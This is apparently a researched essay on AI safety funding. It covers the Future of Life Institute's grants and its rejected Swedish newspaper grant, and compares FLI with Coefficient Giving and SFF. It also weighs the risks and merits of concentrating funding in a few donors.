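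A bigger direct grant went to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington policy organisation. *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (FAS, 2024) describes an 18-month project on how AI affects nuclear deterrence, biological risks, autonomous weapons and cybersecurity. Grantable counts only twelve FLI grants in 2024, worth $6.3 million in total. The FAS grant equals nearly a quarter of that sum, so a few decisions by FLI's staff and directors accounted for most of the money.

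### The rejected Swedish grant

One proposal showed how FLI's checks could fail. In August 2022 FLI sent a letter of intent to a foundation connected to *Nya Dagbladet*, a small Swedish online newspaper, for a media project. FLI wrote that it had approved a $100,000 grant and would transfer the money promptly once the foundation had registered. FLI turned the foundation down in November and never paid it anything.

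Expo, a Swedish group that monitors neo-Nazism, contacted FLI on 15 December and published an article on 13 January 2023 that described the newspaper as pro-Nazi. Critics asked how FLI had missed this and whether the application had benefited because Max Tegmark's brother had written for the paper. They also objected when FLI played down the letter, since "approved" sounded like a decision.

FLI replied in its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023). It said its first check had classed the newspaper as right of centre and critical of the establishment. A later check found the paper endorsing "ethnopluralism", a far-right idea that ethnic groups should stay separate to preserve their cultures. FLI then rejected the proposal, weeks before any journalist got in touch. FLI also said that Tegmark's brother had written without pay and that the proposal included no money for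 him.

According to the statement, FLI's grant process has seven steps. Staff receive a proposal, vet it, decide that they intend to fund it and tell the applicant. After that, they investigate the organisation more thoroughly, send a binding contract and pay. The Swedish proposal failed at the fifth step, the more thorough investigation. FLI argued that the letter wasn't binding and that its due diligence had worked, though too late.

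That defence is only partly convincing. FLI stopped the grant before the press asked about it, which counts strongly against the charge that it knowingly supported extremists. But a letter telling an applicant that FLI has "approved" a grant and will pay promptly is more than a statement of interest, whether or not it is legally binding. FLI also didn't explain in its statement how the proposal reached it, which would have helped to settle the question about Tegmark's brother.

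FLI promised to collect more information about unfamiliar organisations, their staff and their history before taking a proposal further. It also said it would use more internal review and, where appropriate, outside review. These changes address the main fault, which was that FLI told the applicant yes before finishing its checks.

### Where the 2025 money went

The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025. It gave $26.7 million (58%) in grants to charitable organisations, spent $17.6 million (38%) on its own programmes, and spent the remaining $1.9 million on management. The largest programme costs were marketing and communications ($5.8 million), staff ($4.5 million), legal and professional fees ($3.9 million), and "contracts and awards" ($2.0 million). These totals don't fully separate grants from campaigning, because FLI has supported some religious outreach through grants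 and some through contracts.

FLI doesn't publish how much of its grant money goes to technical AI safety, but its lists of fellows and projects allow a rough estimate. The 14 PhD fellows in the classes of 2022 to 2025 would have cost between $0.9 million and $1.5 million in 2025 if all of them were still drawing funds, and three postdocs would have added about $0.3 million. Four of the power concentration projects look at least partly technical. At the average grant size, they would add $1.2 million, assuming FLI recorded all of it in 2025. The total is roughly $2.3 million to $3 million, or about a tenth of the year's grants.

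The true share could be quite different. Even if FLI spent the full budgets for its power concentration and multistakeholder engagement calls in 2025, those two calls, the fellowships and the three direct grants with published amounts would total only about $12 million, less than half of the $26.7 million. The other five direct grants on the 2025 list must make up part of the difference, and some of it may have gone to FLI's sister charities, as in earlier years. Unless much of the rest paid for technical research that FLI hasn't publicised, the institute now spends more on marketing than on technical AI safety grants.

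## FLI beside Open Philanthropy and SFF, and the dispute over concentrated funding

FLI has not become one of the biggest grantmakers in AI safety, though Buterin's gift could have made it one. In 2025 it gave about 7% of the combined total from FLI, SFF and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and its share has probably fallen below 3% in 2026.

### The three budgets

Coefficient Giving more than doubled its AI commitments in 2025 and expects to nearly triple them in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The figures cover technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding", which means recruiting and training people for the field.

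SFF recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round, but some of that went to biosecurity and other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the 89 recipients by the work they do and puts the AI share at about $29.4 million, with a range of $28.2 million to $30.6 million.

| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Share of 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (AI) | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected | 86% |
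| SFF | $24.0 million (all causes) | $29.4 million (AI) | $20–40 million planned (all causes) | 7% |
| FLI (all grants) | $7.3 million | $26.7 million | – | 7% |

If FLI gives the same amount in 2026 and SFF's giving is in the middle of its range, Coefficient Giving's share will be about 95%. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, about twice the last known assets of the Lightcone Foundation, which holds what remains of FLI's endowment.

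These shares are rough, and the Coefficient Giving figure is probably too low because the organization's total doesn't mention AI policy, which it also funds. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, counts about $400 million in published Coefficient Giving grants for 2025, though a commitment can cover several years of spending.

SFF's total includes $9.7 million in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere, so the amount paid may be lower. He also gives outside SFF. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports $51 million in grants for 2024, about twice the $24.0 million listed for that year's two rounds in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

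FLI's figure is the most inflated of the three because it includes grants for religious outreach and media, and possibly transfers to sister charities. FLI's technical AI safety grants probably came to $3 million at most in 2025, less than 1% of Coefficient Giving's total.

### What each funder pays for

Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI safety and finds most of its grants through its own research, though it also takes applications and runs RFPs. It favours established teams that can absorb a lot of money:

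- Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving: $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever.
- Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be working against their developers: more than $70 million over two years.
- Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress: $68 million over three years.

The Resolution grant is almost exactly what FLI used to set up the Lightcone Foundation.

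Coefficient Giving has also become much faster at approving grants. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman is starting an institute to get top mathematicians working on AI safety. But Coefficient Giving expects to turn down many proposals, even good ones, because it wants to prioritize the grants it considers most important.

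SFF makes smaller grants, averaging about $386,000 in 2025. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Applicants can submit a single form at any time of year, but they are guaranteed a place in the next round only if one of SFF's volunteer grantmakers first approves a small early grant. The early grant usually arrives within a month of approval, while the full round takes six to eight months. Independent researchers need a fiscal sponsor.

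SFF also divides up the judging. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a main track with six recommenders and two smaller tracks, for freedom and fairness, with three each. Recommenders on any track could assess any eligible application, and they often disagreed. PIBBSS, a research group that borrows ideas from the study of living systems, got $12,000 from the main track and $1,002,000 from the freedom track. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence, got $46,000 and $1,561,000 from the same two tracks. Two of the main track's recommenders run MIRI, which may explain its small grant from that track, but PIBBSS's results show how much an applicant can gain from a second set of judges.

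FLI is the hardest of the three to approach, since it takes no unsolicited requests and has no fellowship or call open.

### New donors in 2026

The bulletin's table suggests that the field as a whole is becoming less dependent on Coefficient Giving, even as Coefficient Giving pulls away from FLI and SFF. Coefficient Giving supplied roughly three quarters of the money listed for 2025. For 2026 its share is a little over half, because several other funders have grown or appeared:

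| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |

The bulletin doesn't list FLI, and some of its numbers are guesses. It doubles Longview's growth in the first half of the year to get an annual figure, and the OpenAI Foundation had announced only $130 million in grants. Some money is also counted twice, because funders give to each other. But even if the new funders give only half of what the bulletin projects, they will give more than ten times as much as FLI did in 2025.

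Longview mostly advises rich donors on where to give. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, is interested in AI misuse, cooperation between AI systems and whether AI systems can be harmed. Lightcone Commons, which has no connection to the Lightcone Foundation, uses SFF's method and plans four rounds a year. Its first backers include Tallinn and Moskovitz, so it adds new judges but not many new donors.

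The OpenAI Foundation is a new source of money, but a group that investigates OpenAI could hardly rely on it, because the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and one of the company's co-founders runs the foundation's work on AI resilience. The foundation also has only two people to give away an expected $250 million for AI safety, which leaves them little time to look closely at unfamiliar applicants.

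Employees of AI companies are another source of funding. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Coefficient Giving is planning for a possible wave of new philanthropy, though it doesn't know how much will come or when. Some of this giving has already begun on a small scale. *My 2025 donations so far* (2025) describes a donor who cashed out some OpenAI equity and gave away about $360,000, more than ten times as much as in any earlier year. That included $100,000 for "live theory", an unusual research programme that SFF also supports. A thousand donors like this would make a difference to projects that large funders find too strange.

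### When a donor disappears

The FTX Future Fund is the clearest case of what can go wrong when funding is concentrated. Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched it in early 2022, and by September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and related causes. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's team resigned, warning that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its promises. Organisations that had hired people or signed leases had no money to pay for them, and some that had already received grants faced demands from the bankruptcy estate to return them.

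The Future Fund gave many outside people budgets to make grants. This spread its decisions fairly widely but didn't protect grantees, because all the money came from one company. SFF has the same weakness. Twelve recommenders can correct each other's mistakes about a research group, but they can't replace the money if Tallinn stops giving.

Separate donors can also lose money at the same time. Tallinn tied his minimum annual giving to the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, by promising at least 20,000 times its lowest price each year. In 2024 that price was $2,100, so the minimum was $42 million. FLI's wealth also came from cryptocurrency, and it had heavy investment losses in 2022, the year FTX failed. Much of the new money depends on the value of AI companies, so a crash in AI shares could hurt several funders at once, as the cryptocurrency crash did in 2022.

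A donor can do damage without going bankrupt, as Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, did in 2024 when it withdrew from several areas that made up a small part of its giving. In a December 2024 post on funding gaps, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. He wrote that it had stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could have feelings, and the rationality community around the forum LessWrong.

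Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, was one of the people affected. He told donors that Lightcone had lost access to Good Ventures' money, which had paid for a large part of its work, and he blamed concerns about reputation more than doubts about the quality of that work. Moskovitz replied that each area he funded drew on his attention and reputation as well as his money, and that he didn't want to answer for work he couldn't fully stand behind. Open Philanthropy said it hoped other donors would take over.

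Moskovitz's position is reasonable for a private donor, who has no obligation to fund LessWrong. But in explaining it, he also concedes the critics' main point, since a project could lose its funding for reasons that had little to do with whether it reduced the risk from AI. When one couple supplies over half the money, people in the field have to worry about that couple's reputation too.

An organisation that gets most of its income from one donor will hesitate to criticise that donor's strategy or take up a cause that might embarrass the donor. This effect is hard to measure because people seldom admit to censoring themselves. In one small example from FLI's own history, GiveWell thought in 2015 that FLI had been less frank because it hoped to get a grant.

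### The case for a few large funders

The best argument for concentrated funding is that the alternative may be less money and no more diversity. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, tried to become less dependent on Open Philanthropy after getting about 45% of its money from it in 2022. According to EA Funds' grant report *April 2023* (2023), the fund was spending about $1 million a month and wanted to raise at least $10 million for the coming year. Open Philanthropy supported the effort by offering $2 for every $1 from small donors, up to $3.5 million. The bulletin now puts the fund's yearly giving at about $3 million, though this is a guess because the fund hasn't published a payout report in a long time. Small donors do not seem to have made up the difference.

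SFF has also tried to bring in other donors. It gave applicants a better evaluation if they agreed to take some of their money as a matching pledge. In its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), it published recommendations that Tallinn's money didn't cover, in the hope that other donors would fund them. Tallinn wanted applicants to fundraise more widely because SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested".

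Another argument for concentrated funding is expertise. A funder with 70 specialists is better able than a rich donor with little spare time to tell promising alignment research from work that only sounds relevant. Large funders can also make bets that nobody else could. Redwood's grant comes to more than $35 million a year, more than SFF recommended for all 89 of its recipients in 2025.

That comparison is also an argument against concentrated funding. If Coefficient Giving dropped Redwood, SFF would have to spend an entire round to replace the money. As Coefficient Giving's grants grow, fewer other funders could replace them.

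Coordination is the weakest of the three arguments. Separate funders can avoid paying twice for the same work by talking to each other. A rejected applicant needs another funder who will review the proposal with different assumptions. On balance, the field is better off with Coefficient Giving's billion dollars than without it, but it would benefit further if two or three other funders were big enough to make up for Coefficient Giving's mistakes.

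### FLI as a counterweight

FLI pays for some work that the others mostly don't. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In October 2025 it launched a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Its grants to a family policy institute, a film producer and religious groups have no close equivalent among SFF's 2025 recipients. Coefficient Giving highlights research organisations in its account of its recent work and doesn't mention public campaigns.

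SFF also funds this side of the argument. In 2025 it gave MIRI $1.6 million, most of it as a matching pledge, and gave another $1.6 million to the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and argues for regulation. FLI stands out for its own campaigning and its interest in audiences that AI safety groups have usually ignored. This is the part of FLI's work that Buterin objects to.

FLI has done much less than SFF for people whom Good Ventures turned away. SFF recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone Infrastructure and $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank on Todd's list. It also supported several researchers in agent foundations, including John Wentworth, who got $258,000. Todd said that this field, the mathematical study of how goals and reasoning work, mostly fell below Open Philanthropy's bar. None of these grants is among the direct grants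 FLI describes for 2025. SFF has only slightly more money to give than FLI, but it offers a researcher with an unfashionable idea a much better second chance at funding.

FLI is only partly independent of Tallinn, who finances SFF, helped found FLI and sits on its board. FLI has softened its wording about his influence and now describes him as one of five directors, all under the same conflict-of-interest policy. He spends about an hour a week on FLI, according to its 2024 tax return on Siviq, so he doesn't run it. But he was on the founding board of the Lightcone Foundation, FLI's main source of money. If he changed his mind about AI policy, it would affect both SFF and FLI.

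The link to Good Ventures matters less. FLI's early grants from Open Philanthropy ended in 2020. Some of the 2022 Open Philanthropy fellows were also Buterin fellows, and Open Philanthropy and FLI split the cost of funding them equally. The $161,865 that FLI paid to Good Ventures that year for an AI fellowship was almost certainly FLI's half.

FLI's strongest claim to independence is that it refuses money from AI companies, naming Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, even though Musk paid for its first grants. It also takes no government money. As more funding comes from people who own shares in AI companies, a funder without that interest becomes more valuable to groups that want to criticise those companies. Tallinn complicates this too, since he was an early investor in Anthropic, but FLI's endowment came from Buterin and doesn't depend on Anthropic's success.

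### One political network?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and other critics see these funders and the groups they support as a single political network. They say that a few rich donors fund dozens of groups that appear independent, and that these groups create the impression of broad demand for AI regulation.

This is partly true. Tallinn has several roles, and he and Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic, which has supported some AI regulation. They now fund Lightcone Commons together. The funders also share grantees. Encode, which campaigns for AI laws, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism received money from FLI in 2024 and from SFF in 2025. Readers of a letter signed by five groups should know that those groups may have only two or three donors among them.

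But the critics are wrong to treat the donors as having one plan. Good Ventures stopped funding groups that Tallinn continued to support. Buterin, whose money funds FLI, publicly opposes its political strategy. FLI makes its fellows promise to donate half their pay if they join Anthropic, even on a safety team, which would be odd if FLI belonged to a network that exists to help Anthropic. The donors' grants don't fit neatly into one political camp either, since SFF supports a right-leaning think tank and FLI supports a family policy institute.

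A shared donor also doesn't make an argument false. Tobacco companies' research deserved suspicion because the companies profited from its conclusions. Tallinn and Moskovitz could profit from regulation that favoured Anthropic, so similar suspicion is fair where a proposal would help Anthropic against smaller rivals. It makes much less sense for a pause or a ban on superintelligence, which would cost Anthropic's investors a great deal.
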